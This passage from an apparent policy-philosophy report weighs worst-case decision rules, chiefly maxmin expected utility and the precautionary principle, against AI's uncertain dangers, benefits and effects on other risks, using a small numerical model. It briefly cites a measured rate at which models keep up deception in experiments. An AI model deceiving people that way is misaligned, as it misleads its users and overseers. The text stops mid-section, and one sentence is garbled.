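# Worst-case reasoning about AI when its benefits and its effects on other risks are also uncertain

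## Worst-case rules and the calculation that counts only the danger

Worst-case reasoning compares options by how badly they could turn out, rather than by how they turn out on average, when outcomes are uncertain. In debates about artificial intelligence, it usually supports restraint. Estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe range from about one in a thousand to one in four, and the evidence does not settle which estimate is right. A cautious regulator may plan for the higher figure, and building the system then seems not to be worth the risk.

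Other things are uncertain besides the size of the danger. The benefits of AI could be large or slight, and AI could make other catastrophes, such as pandemics and wars, more or less likely. If one country rejects the technology, someone else may build it. A regulator who assumes the worst about the danger and treats everything else as settled is being cautious about only one of several uncertain quantities. Would worst-case rules still favour restraint if she were cautious about all of them? Answering that requires an exact statement of the rules and a calculation simple enough to redo by hand. The calculation starts with two options: proceed (develop or deploy the AI system in question) and reject (do neither).

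### Risk and ambiguity

Decision theorists speak of risk when the chooser knows the probabilities, as in roulette, and of ambiguity when she is unsure which probabilities are right. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) gives the classic demonstration that people treat the two differently. Two urns each hold 100 balls, all red or black. Urn A has 50 of each colour, and the mix in urn B is unknown. You choose an urn and a colour, and you win 100 dollars if a ball of that colour is drawn. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but with either colour they prefer to draw from urn A.

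No assignment of probabilities fits these choices. If you prefer betting on black from A to betting on black from B, you must think black has less than an even chance in B. By the same reasoning, you must think the same of red. But one of the two colours has to come up, so their chances must add to one.

This was awkward for the statistician Leonard Savage's theory. His axioms of 1954 imply that a rational person acts as if she had a single probability for every event and maximised expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Another of Ellsberg's urns holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet on red, which has a known chance of one third, than on black. But most would also rather bet on "black or yellow", which has a known chance of two thirds, than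 on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets differs from the first only in that yellow now pays in both. These choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that a payoff shared by two options should not affect the choice between them. Ellsberg claimed that many reasonable people make such choices deliberately, and that an orderly rule describes what they do.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues firmly that a guess about AI catastrophe is more like urn B than urn A. He uses the example of a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Judging by those sides alone, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. But you know of only one star, so the evidence directly supports a probability of only 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Only two sides certainly lack a star,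 so the probability could be as high as 4/6, which he calls Plausibility. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from ignorance about the three unseen sides, not from the randomness of the roll.

Lohn argues that most of the uncertainty about AI is ignorance. Researchers can measure how often a model keeps up a deception in an experiment (he cites a figure of 85%), but they cannot infer from that frequency when a model would start deceiving people or how society would respond. They also have no record of past AI catastrophes to count. In one study Lohn cites, a "concerned" group put the probability of catastrophe at 0.25 and a group of sceptics put it at 0.001, a 250-fold gap.

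The same probability can come from very different states of knowledge. Lohn splits an expert's opinion into certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance, which add up to one. A probability of 0.25 could come from an expert who thinks she knows all she needs to know, with a split of (0.25, 0.75, 0), or from one who knows almost nothing and divides the little she knows one to three, with a split of (0.001, 0.003, 0.996). A minister who hears only "25%" cannot tell which expert gave it. Lohn does not promise that his measures will be more accurate than probabilities. They also put numbers on something nobody knows, and analysts have had less practice with them.

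Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that nobody can even list the harms from frontier AI to which probabilities should be assigned. A drug regulator worried about liver damage, by contrast, knows what the harm looks like and wants to know how often the drug causes it. They propose that some teams write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate the odds and losses for each. This is a fair warning about any model that, like the one below, groups all disasters together as "catastrophe". Grouping them makes the arithmetic possible but leaves out every harm that falls short of catastrophe.

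### Maxmin expected utility

If the evidence leaves several probabilities standing, one response is to keep them all. Call the collection of probability assignments and parameter values that the evidence does not rule out the admissible set. Maxmin expected utility, or maxmin for short, gives each option its lowest expected utility over that set and picks the option whose lowest value is highest. The rule owes its standard foundation to two economists, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989. In symbols, the value of an option $f$ is

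$$V(f) = \min_{P \in C} \sum_s P(s)\, u(f(s))$$

where $s$ runs over the possible states of the world, $u(f(s))$ is the utility of what $f$ yields in state $s$, and $C$ is the admissible set.

Applied to the urns, with utility 100 for winning and 0 for losing, the rule gives a bet on urn A a value of 50. If every mix in urn B is admissible, a bet on either colour from it is worth 0, since the urn may contain no balls of that colour. If you could rule out any mix more lopsided than 40 to 60, each bet on urn B would be worth 40. The rule therefore favours urn A in both cases and for both colours, as Ellsberg described. The bet on black is valued using one admissible mix and the bet on red using another, because no single mix is the worst for both.

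Gilboa and Schmeidler did not simply postulate the formula. They set out conditions on a person's preferences and proved that she meets them exactly when she chooses as if by maxmin, for some utility function and some set $C$. Several of the conditions are routine (her ranking is complete and transitive, for instance). The distinctive one is uncertainty aversion, and the idea behind it is hedging. If you are indifferent between two options, the axiom requires that you find a mixture of them at least as good as either. Take the bets on black and on red from urn B, and let a fair coin decide which of them you hold. With $k$ black balls in the urn, your chance of winning is

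$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{k}{100} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{100-k}{100} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

whatever $k$ is. The coin has turned two ambiguous bets into an ordinary even-money one, worth 50 where each ingredient was worth 0 or 40. Someone who maximises expected utility with a single probability, and who is indifferent between the two bets to start with, gains nothing from the coin. A companion axiom, certainty independence, keeps the effect within bounds: if you mix two options in the same proportion with the same sure outcome, your ranking of them stays as it was, because a sure outcome hedges nothing.

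In the theorem, the set $C$ is derived from the person's preferences, so it does not reflect only her evidence. Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, note that a larger set can reflect poorer information or a more cautious attitude. In arguments about AI, then, "the highest credible estimate" may depend on a person's caution as well as on the evidence. Gilboa and Schmeidler also allow another reading, in which $C$ contains the distributions that are possible in a statistical problem. This is closer to the admissible set as defined above, and under it their axioms lead to the minimax criterion that the statistician Abraham Wald put forward in 1950.

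Maxmin differs from outcome maximin, an older and cruder rule that ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Outcome maximin gives no guidance on Ellsberg's urns, because every bet might lose. On AI, it lets even a tiny chance of catastrophe decide the choice. Suppose that rejecting were completely safe and that proceeding carried a one-in-a-trillion chance of catastrophe. Outcome maximin would favor rejecting, however large the benefits, while maxmin would favor proceeding for any benefit worth having. The philosopher John Rawls defended outcome maximin only for choices that meet special conditions. The two rules agree under complete ignorance, when the admissible set contains every probability from 0 to 1, because an option's lowest expected utility is then the utility of its worst outcome. Maxmin can therefore distinguish remote dangers from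 likely ones only to the extent that evidence narrows the set.

### Is ambiguity aversion a bias?

Many people accept that Ellsberg's choices are common but deny that they are rational. So8res, a writer on the forum LessWrong, describes a coin whose chance of heads lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. One bet wins 60 cents on heads and loses 50 on tails, and a second wins 60 cents on tails and loses 50 on heads. Someone who follows maxmin values each bet at minus 6 cents and refuses it, but accepts the two together because the pair yields 10 cents for certain. Yet whatever single probability one gives to heads, at least one of the bets is worth taking alone, and in real life the second bet is often never offered. So8res grants that an agent could consistently choose as maxmin recommends, but concludes that ambiguity aversion in humans is a bias.

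Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, support this argument with choices that unfold over time. In one example, adapted here to the 90-ball urn, you can pay a fee for a contract that pays out on yellow. You then learn whether the ball is yellow, and if it is not, you bet on red or black. Someone with Ellsberg's preferences who sticks to her plans will bet on black if she paid the fee and on red if she did not. Yet by then she cannot recover the fee, and it has no bearing on whether the ball is red or black. In other examples, she turns down free information. They argue that people are applying a habit that is sensible in ordinary life, where whoever offers you a bet on an unknown urn may have filled it, to a setting where it does not belong.

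Experiments in *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance* (Fox and Tversky, 1995) give the critics some support. People showed ambiguity aversion when they valued a clear bet and a vague one side by side, but it seemed to disappear when they valued only one of them. We would not expect a settled preference to depend on whether people compare the two bets.

The usual reply concerns what people are entitled to believe rather than how they behave. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, argue that choosing a single probability without information is arbitrary, and that it is more rational to admit one lacks grounds for the choice than to pretend to have them. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *Rejoinder*, concede that the Bayesian method, which assigns one probability to each event, does not explain what makes a belief reasonable.

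The reply seems to me-too-quick defences of maxmin less help than it first appears.

The reply is a good reason to keep a set of probabilities, but it does not show that we should judge each option by the worst member of the set.

### The common model

A small model shows what each rule recommends and why. Catastrophe has the value 0 and survival without AI has the value 1. Four quantities describe the choice.

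| Quantity | Meaning | Range in the common example |
|---|---|---|
| AI danger, $p$ | Probability that proceeding causes a catastrophe | 0.01 to 0.10 |
| Benefit, $b$ | Gain from AI if no catastrophe occurs, as a fraction of the value of life without it | 0 to 0.5 |
| Background risk, $q$ | Probability of catastrophe from other causes if AI is rejected | 0.05 to 0.30 |
| Offset, $r$ | Fraction of the background risk that AI removes (negative if AI adds to it) | 0.2 to 0.8 |

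The ranges are illustrative, and the argument does not depend on their being close to the truth. A fifth quantity, leakage ($s$), is the fraction of the AI danger that remains after rejection because others build the system. It is zero unless stated otherwise.

Rejecting leaves the world exposed to the background risk and nothing else, so

$$V(\text{reject}) = 1 - q.$$

Proceeding pays off only if the world escapes two things. It escapes the AI danger with probability $1-p$. AI removes a fraction $r$ of the background risk, which leaves $(1-r)q$, and the world escapes that with probability $1-(1-r)q$. If it escapes both, life is worth $1+b$. Hence

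$$V(\text{proceed}) = (1-p)\,(1-(1-r)q)\,(1+b).$$

Multiplying the two survival probabilities assumes that the AI catastrophe and the background catastrophe are independent once the four quantities are fixed. The model also treats all catastrophes as equally bad.

### Counting only the danger

The familiar argument for restraint is a special case. We get it by ignoring the background risk (setting $q$ to 0, which also eliminates $r$) and fixing the benefit at 0.05, a 5% improvement on life without AI. Only the danger is then uncertain, ranging from 0.01 to 0.10.

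Rejecting is now worth exactly 1. Proceeding is worth $0.99 \times 1.05$, or about 1.04, if the danger is at the low end of its range, and $0.90 \times 1.05 = 0.945$ if it is at the high end. Under maxmin, rejecting is the better choice because the worst-case value of proceeding, 0.945, is less than 1.

The break-even point is easy to find. Proceeding falls below 1 when $(1-p)(1+b) < 1$, which rearranges to

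$$p > \frac{b}{1+b}.$$

With $b$ at 0.05, the threshold is about 4.8%. Maxmin rejects whenever the highest admissible danger exceeds this threshold, and the rest of the range doesn't matter. New evidence that the danger might be as low as one in a million would not change the verdict as long as 10% stayed admissible, but evidence that ruled out everything above 4% would reverse it.

The result therefore depends on the highest danger included in the set. If the set includes both groups from the study that Lohn cites, that danger is 0.25, and proceeding is worth 0.79 at worst. If it includes only the sceptics, maxmin favours proceeding. The result also depends on how opinions are combined. Lohn imagines two experts who put 15% and 20% on catastrophe and the rest on no catastrophe. Multiplying their figures gives 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe, 0.68 for agreement on none and 0.29 for conflict.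 Dempster's rule, a standard method for combining independent evidence, discards the conflict and rescales. This yields $0.03/0.71$, or 4.2%, which is just under the threshold, so maxmin favours proceeding. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which yields a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. Anyone who takes 0.32 as the highest admissible danger will reject proceeding. Lohn warns that Plausibility is not always an upper bound on probability, especially where experts conflict, so using it as one is also a judgement call.

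Averaging does not remove the difficulty for a Bayesian, because her verdict depends on the mean danger, which depends on how she spreads her confidence over the range. If she spreads it evenly from 0.01 to 0.10, the mean is 5.5%, proceeding is worth 0.992, and she rejects it. If she gives equal weight to each doubling of the danger, the mean is about 3.9%, proceeding is worth 1.009, and she proceeds. Both look like honest ways to express ignorance. Gilboa and colleagues object to this arbitrariness, which in this example determines whether she proceeds.

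In the one-sided calculation, rejecting corresponds to urn A, with a known value of exactly 1, and proceeding corresponds to urn B. But the value of rejecting looks certain only because the calculation sets the background risk to zero, and the threshold is 4.8% only because the benefit is fixed at 0.05. Both could change when $b$, $q$ and $r$ are ranges too.

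## When caution about catastrophe is justified, and whether it forbids itself

Even if we keep many probabilities, we need a further reason to judge options by the worst of them. The best-known defence comes from political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what position they would hold in it. He thought they would use outcome maximin. Because he considered this rule unusual, he explained what makes it suitable for this choice.

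### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's core principle

Rawls listed three conditions that favor using maximin. The chooser cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or has very little confidence in the ones she assigns. She cares very little, if at all, about gains above the minimum the rule guarantees her. And the options she turns down could have outcomes she could hardly accept. Rawls said the case for maximin is strongest when all three conditions hold, and he did not propose the rule for general use.

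The philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied Rawls's three conditions to environmental policy in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). The precautionary principle is a family of principles, found in many environmental treaties, under which governments should act against serious threats without waiting for scientific certainty. Gardiner's version applies only when all three conditions hold, and it then recommends the option that avoids the worst outcome. Suppose option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or earn you a slap on the wrist. B looks like the sensible choice if you have no idea of the odds, but it would look less sensible if you knew that A was almost certain to pay.

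Gardiner also requires the threat to be credible, and he counts only outcomes that are in some suitable sense realistic. Without such a limit, any action could be blocked by imagining a catastrophe it might cause. In this report's terms, a credible danger is one that remains in the admissible set given the evidence.

For AI, the argument runs as follows.

1. Nobody can reliably say how probable it is that proceeding will cause a catastrophe.
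2. The catastrophe is credible, and no one could accept it.
3. Rejecting AI guarantees a tolerable minimum.
4. People care very little about what AI would add to that minimum.
5. In such a case, we should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

If these premises hold, we should reject AI. The first is partly true in the common example, where nobody knows the probability of catastrophe but the evidence puts it between 1% and 10%. Most people who worry about AI will accept the second. The third holds only if the background risk is zero, as it was in the one-sided calculation.

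The fourth premise concerns AI's benefits, and in the common model it means that $b$ is close to zero. If $b$ is 0.001, the break-even danger is about 0.1%, and almost any danger worth discussing exceeds it. If $b$ is 0.5, the break-even danger is a third, and proceeding is worth 1.35 even when the danger is 10%. You could defend the premise by arguing either that AI won't achieve much, or that it will achieve a lot but people whose lives are already good have little use for more. The second defence may persuade a healthy person in a rich country, but it is less likely to persuade someone with a disease that AI might help to cure.

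Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that Gardiner's conditions make the choice too easy to teach us much, because several rules that often conflict with maximin agree with it there. The common model supports his objection. If the background risk is zero and we know nothing about the danger, rejecting yields 1, and proceeding yields either $1+b$ or 0. Outcome maximin therefore rejects. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best achievable outcome is smallest. That shortfall is $b$ if we reject and 1 if we proceed, so this rule also rejects when $b$ is below 1. Treating the two outcomes as equally likely makes proceeding worth $(1+b)/2$, which again favors rejecting when $b$ is below 1. When $b$ exceeds 1, only maximin still rejects. We therefore cannot learn from a case in which AI adds almost nothing which rule to follow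 when it might add a great deal. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and denies that Gardiner's principle matches our intuitions even about the central cases.

### Gambling with everyone's survival

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) opens *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* with an offer that anyone would refuse. You are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when the bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release the language model GPT-5. He thinks Altman had even more reason to hold back, because nobody knew the odds, eight billion lives were at stake instead of four, and Altman had not asked the people he would be putting at risk.

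The taxi example is little help in deciding whether survival deserves special priority, because five minutes are worth so little. If they are five extra minutes in a life with forty years left, $b$ is about 0.00000024 and the break-even danger is about one in four million. A 1% danger is some 40,000 times too high, so refusing the ride is already the right choice under ordinary expected utility. A proper test would need a passenger with much more to gain, such as one on the way to hospital with a burst appendix. Häggström grants that GPT-5 might do far more good than saving five minutes, but holds that the harm if things go wrong is many orders of magnitude greater than the good the company intends. That is also a claim about $b$. In the common example $b$ can be as high as 0.5, in which case the loss from catastrophe is only twice the gain from success.

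Häggström would not object to a model whose chance of ending civilisation was $10^{-30}$, and he does not say that extinction is a loss that no benefit could outweigh. He points out that even crossing a street could in principle start a chain of events that ends in global disaster, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start a world war in 1914. If the model's chance of ending civilisation were one in a million, the expected death toll would be 8,000 people. He thinks this deserves very serious weight but does not treat it as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to the puzzles about Pascal's wager.

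The dispute is therefore over how much risk from AI to accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter", and he puts his own at 2%. According to Häggström, Aaronson accepts this risk because AI might save us from the many other threats we face. The common model gives a similar break-even risk, about 2.1%, if AI removes 40% of a 5% background risk and brings no other benefit. Häggström declines to give his own figure, but says it is far below the present risk, which he judges to be well into double-digit percentages.

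Anyone who thinks the present risk is lower can reject that last step. Häggström answers that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a system. In effect, this rule keeps high estimates in the admissible set until someone rules them out. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb did not meet such a standard. They thought it very unlikely that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but their report called for more work on the question, and the test went ahead anyway.

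Neither expected utility nor maxmin accounts for consent. Häggström concedes that the medical idea of informed consent doesn't carry over neatly. Giving every person a veto would block all large engineering projects, but without a veto some people bear a risk they never accepted. He asks instead for elections in which voters are well informed and AI risk is the central campaign issue. This seems right as far as it goes, but an informed electorate could vote to proceed, and it would still need some way to weigh the danger against the benefit.

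### What is lost by avoiding the worst case

In *Maximin*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2020) thinks that the maximin rule is generally a terrible idea for regulators, because following it will probably leave people worse off. He makes exceptions when the worst case is so bad, or likely enough, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify eliminating it anyway, when very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones, and when regulators can list the outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Economists call this last situation Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, and it is the most extreme form of ambiguity.

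In 2024 Sunstein returned to Knightian uncertainty and considered the objections to using maximin under it. One objection is that the argument for maximin is trivial, because it is obvious even without Rawls that you should pay a dollar to remove a possible catastrophe. Real precautions usually require giving up much more. Eliminating the worst cases from AI would also eliminate what Sunstein calls extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Steel makes the same objection to Gardiner's principle.

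Past applications give some support to the complaint. Gardiner thought that genetically modified crops met his conditions, and the political theorist Jon Elster used maximin to argue against nuclear power. Sunstein says both examples now look badly out of date. Aggressive regulation of the crops might have deprived very poor people of a cheap source of food, a gain they would hardly have thought they could do without.

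Another objection, which economists raised against Rawls himself, is that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin. Such a person would turn down a 99.9999% chance of great wealth because the remaining 0.0001% is terrible, and accept an option that is sure to end badly. Sunstein replies that this example assumes known probabilities. Under Knightian uncertainty there are none, so choosing the safer option doesn't show how a person would treat known risks. He admits that the reply is weaker when the evidence sets bounds on the probability. If we know that the chance of disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05%, outcome maximin still requires us to avoid it, no matter what we give up.

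The choice of worst-case rule matters a good deal here. Maxmin expected utility takes the highest probability in Sunstein's range, 0.05%, and weighs it against the benefit. With no background risk, it favours proceeding when $b$ exceeds about 0.0005. Someone who follows this rule is pessimistic about which probability is right, but not infinitely averse to risk.

Some economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists, since anyone who acts can be described as if she had assigned probabilities. Sunstein replies that an observer could work out subjective probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but it would not follow that the dogs know the odds. He takes most seriously the objection that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. He agrees that regulators can usually place a probability within some range, and he would use breakeven analysis instead of maximin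 when that range is narrow enough. But he asks on what basis anyone could choose between 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% for the chance that AI will produce horrific harm within fifty years.

After answering the objections to maximin, Sunstein still wants regulators to ask how bad the worst case is compared with other bad outcomes, and what they lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, and another has a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin favors the first, but whether that is the right choice depends on what the numbers stand for. Following the rule means giving up a lot for very little if the step from −5 to −6 is a minor nuisance, but the rule looks much better if that step is the difference between life and death.

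If we take the numbers at face value, the rule assumes a lot. When the worst outcome is equally likely under both options, the first option is better on average only if that likelihood exceeds five in six. In Sunstein's regulatory version, which is more lopsided, a new technology might bring either $2 billion a year in net benefits or a net loss of $10 million. The technology is better on average than a ban that yields nothing either way, unless the loss is more than 99.5% likely. Sunstein suggests that in cases like these, regulators might do better to look at the best outcomes than at the worst.

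Both of his questions have an answer in the common model. When the background risk is zero, proceeding is at worst 1 unit worse than rejecting and at best $b$ units better. Rejecting therefore gives up one unit of possible gain for every twenty units of possible loss avoided if $b$ is 0.05, and one for every two if $b$ is 0.5.

Sunstein also describes a society that faces many possible catastrophes with unknown probabilities, along with other hazards that are merely very bad but up to 90% likely. If it spends heavily to remove even one of the possible catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the hazards that are very likely to occur. Yet he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable, for AI as for pandemics and climate change, when the catastrophe is genuine, its probability is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He accepts that we may take too many precautions,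 because they let us sleep better at night. That is hard to reconcile with his example of the society that spends everything on its first precaution. It makes sense only where the precautions cost little compared with what they might prevent, which is close to what Rawls required.

Caution could mean losing very large benefits. Sunstein warns against regulating too quickly when a technology offers "miracles", extraordinary payoffs whose probability is low or unknown, which he suggests may be a mirror image of worst cases. The legal scholar Arden Rowell develops this idea in *Regulating Best-Case Scenarios*, noting that policymakers have a growing literature on catastrophes and almost none on what she calls wonders, such as a cure for cancer or the end of mosquito-borne disease. She attributes the gap partly to loss aversion, the tendency to care more about losing something than about gaining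 something equal. People see a catastrophe as a loss relative to the present and a wonder as a mere bonus.

Rowell's main claims are the modest ones that wonders can happen and that policy can make them more or less likely, so they deserve attention. A psychological explanation of why people neglect wonders does not show that a wonder and a catastrophe of the same apparent size deserve equal weight. A society that forgoes a cure for cancer this decade may still find one in the next, but it cannot recover from extinction. But this is a reason to weigh wonders and catastrophes carefully, which a regulator cannot do if she looks for only one of them.

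### The precaution as a possible catastrophe

If rejecting AI could also lead to disaster, a rule that forbids risking disaster seems to forbid rejecting AI. The philosopher Neil Manson raised this objection to the most extreme form of precaution, which he called the catastrophe principle. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) sets out his argument. Every precautionary principle describes a kind of damage, a level of knowledge about how an activity might cause it, and a remedy. In the catastrophe principle, the damage is catastrophic, and we need to know only that the activity could cause it.

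Manson compares this principle to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that the mere possibility of eternal punishment for unbelievers is reason enough to believe in God. His critics replied that, for all anyone knows, God rewards people who follow the evidence and punishes those who believe out of self-interest, so belief carries the same possible penalty as unbelief. Similarly, any precaution might lead to catastrophe in the long run. A ban on AI, for example, might leave us without the one tool that could have stopped a future plague.

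Steel treats the objection that precaution forbids itself as one half of a dilemma that critics raise against precaution in general. If the precautionary principle means only that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, it is true but trivial. If it requires precaution against every plausible and serious threat, it rules out the regulations it recommends, because they carry threats of their own. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argued that people overlook these threats because they tend to focus on one danger at a time.

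Steel rejects several familiar replies to the objection that precaution forbids itself. One is to ignore threats that fall below some minimum standard of evidence. This rules out fanciful dangers, but the objection returns whenever the precaution's own harms also meet the standard. Another is that a precaution is always against a particular danger, so a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics to prevent infection need not consider resistant bacteria. Steel sees no justification for leaving a plausible and significant harm out of the decision. A third is that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. But enacting a regulation is also an action, so this reply would count against regulations that cause harm.

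Steel's own solution is to make precaution proportional to the threat, a familiar idea that he makes precise with two requirements. Consistency requires that the version of the precautionary principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it, where a version specifies how much knowledge and what degree of harm are enough to justify a given measure. Efficiency requires choosing the less costly of the precautions that pass this test. Steel adds that regulators should avoid versions that let scientific uncertainty prevent them from acting.

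The common example shows how hard it is for a precautionary rule to be consistent. Suppose the rule forbids any option that could add at least 5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Proceeding could add 10 points through the AI danger, so the rule forbids it. But rejecting AI gives up its protection against the background risk, which could add as much as $0.30 \times 0.8$, or 24 points, so the rule forbids that too. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold low enough to forbid proceeding also forbids rejecting. If the background risk were at most 5%, however, rejecting could add no more than 4 points, and the rule would allow it. Whether precaution defeats itself therefore depends partly on facts such as the size of the background risk.

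A regulator whose ban fails the test does not have to leave AI unrestricted. She can look for a weaker measure that is less dangerous than the ban but keeps most of its protection. The incoherence arises in rules that forbid options one at a time. Maxmin compares the options with each other, so it cannot forbid both. The options may tie exactly under maxmin when each could end in extinction and the evidence rules nothing out, which is a problem but not a contradiction.

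### Thresholds and small steps

Proportional versions of precaution have to allow some trade-offs between catastrophic risk and ordinary goods, because otherwise the slightest increase in risk would outweigh any benefit. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) examines two ways of allowing them and proves that each conflicts with an attractive condition on choice, given a weak principle about trade-offs and a technical assumption.

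The first way is to overlook small differences in risk. This conflicts with transitivity, the condition that if you prefer X to Y and Y to Z, you prefer X to Z. Imagine ten AI systems with dangers of 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%, each somewhat more useful than the one before. If a difference of one percentage point is too small to matter, you should prefer the second system to the first, the third to the second, and so on up to the tenth. Transitivity then requires you to prefer the tenth system to the first. But the difference between 1% and 10% is not small, so you should prefer the first to the tenth.

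The other way is to accept any risk below a threshold. This avoids the circle, but it violates a condition that Stefánsson calls sub-alternative dominance, which says roughly that your overall ranking should reflect your rankings of the parts. Suppose you accept any risk below 2%, and two projects each carry an independent risk of 1.5%. You would approve either project by itself but refuse the pair, because together they carry a risk of almost 3%. A government using this rule could not evaluate policies, products or regions separately. It would have to consider at once everything it will ever approve, which no government can do.

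These results assume that the chooser can rank at least some outcomes by likelihood, so they don't apply under complete ignorance. Stefánsson also leaves open whether his conditions are requirements of rationality. He reports that Steel takes the theorems to show which standard principles a defender of precaution has to give up.

Martin Peterson proved that a strict precautionary rule is inconsistent with other norms of choice. Some defenders of the rule replied that his proof left out the cases that matter most, where we cannot compare all the likelihoods or values involved. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, the philosopher Rush Stewart (2024) proves a version that covers those cases, and he mentions slowing down AI research as an example of such a decision. But the rule in his first theorem is very strict. Under this rule, if two options are equally likely to end in catastrophe,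 neither is better, even if one is more likely to bring some lesser good. Stewart grants that a defender of precaution may not want that part.

Adding up small risks is a particular problem for AI, because developers release systems one after another. Häggström points out that if a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and every rival model too. After 35 such releases, humanity's chance of survival would be less than half. In a reply to three philosophers who had asked how humanity might survive powerful AI, Kate Vredenburgh argues that the precautionary principle gives no guidance on whether to judge each release or the whole series. A regulator who considers one release sees a tiny risk and a real benefit and will probably have to allow it, but one who considers the whole series may have to stop it. Vredenburgh expects politicians to judge releases one at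 a time, taking the same short view they have taken of climate change.

Maxmin avoids this problem when the danger and the benefit come in the same small portions. Suppose there are 100 releases, each with a danger of at most 0.1% and each adding 0.05% to the value of life. Together, the danger is at most about 9.5% and the benefit is about 5%. A regulator with a fixed danger threshold of 2% would approve every release but refuse the series as a whole. Maxmin compares each danger with its own benefit. It rejects each release because the break-even danger is only 0.05%, and it rejects the whole series because, at worst, life would be worth about 0.95 of its value without the releases. If most of the benefit came from the early systems and most of the danger from the later ones, the sensible policy would be to stop partway, but a regulator who could only approve or refuse the whole series would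 not have that option.

Maxmin still partly faces the problem of separate evaluation. In the earlier example of two bets on a coin of uncertain bias, someone who follows maxmin refuses each bet alone but accepts both together.

### One standard for dangers, benefits and rescues

Manson's objection and Sunstein's miracles together suggest a demand for parity. Anyone who accepts speculative evidence of an AI catastrophe must also accept equally speculative evidence of AI's benefits and of catastrophes that AI would prevent. Parity rules out a common way of arguing, in which a regulator treats worried forecasters' opinions as evidence of danger but waits for completed clinical trials before counting a medical benefit.

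It also rules out trusting a source on AI's benefits but not on its dangers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written at length about how AI could transform the world for the better, and Häggström reports that Amodei put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent in 2023. Someone who believes Amodei that the cures are possible has no good reason to dismiss what he says about the danger.

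The philosopher Hans Jonas, an early advocate of precaution, held that we should heed prophecies of doom more than prophecies of bliss, though Turner and Hartzell complain that he never says how much more. Jonas can still accept parity between dangers and benefits as stated here, because it concerns which possibilities enter the admissible set, not how much weight they then get. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) offers a principled reason for unequal weights. It argues that the precautionary principle is better founded on risk-avoidance, which gives bad outcomes extra weight even when we know how likely they are, than on aversion to ambiguity. A person who takes this view can admit speculative cures and speculative disasters by the same test and still give more weight to the disasters.

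Parity also leaves open how strict the common standard should be. If bare possibility is enough, Manson's objection returns, because every option might lead to ruin. Turner and Hartzell point out that if the standard is too strict, the principle no longer applies to the uncertain threats it was meant for. A standard between these extremes requires people to judge whether a mechanism is plausible and whether the experts who describe it have earned any trust, so one claim may meet it while another fails.

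Even when both pass, they may not affect the verdict equally. In the one-sided calculation, the benefit is 0.05 and the danger is at most 10%, so proceeding is worth 0.945 at worst and rejecting is worth 1. If the set also includes speculative benefits as high as 0.5, 5, or 50, maxmin still rejects, because the lowest value of proceeding is still 0.945.

A speculative rescue is different, because it lowers the value of rejecting. Suppose that the same standard of evidence admits a background risk of up to 10%, perhaps from a pandemic, and that AI would certainly remove it. Rejecting is then worth 0.90 at worst, and maxmin favours proceeding. But the claim that AI would remove the risk is also speculative. If the evidence leaves open that AI would do nothing about the pandemic, proceeding is worth only $0.945 \times 0.90 \approx 0.85$ at worst, and maxmin favours rejecting again. Maxmin favours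 proceeding only if the evidence shows that AI would remove at least 52% of the background risk.

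## Uncertain benefits

Speculative cures make no difference to maxmin if they only raise the top of the range of benefits, but the bottom of the range does matter. The one-sided calculation fixed the benefit at 0.05, but a regulator who admits that AI might do far more good than that should also admit that it might do less. In the common example, the benefit runs from 0 to 0.5. We keep the background risk at zero for now, so rejecting is worth exactly 1 however much good AI would have done.

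### Only the lowest benefit counts

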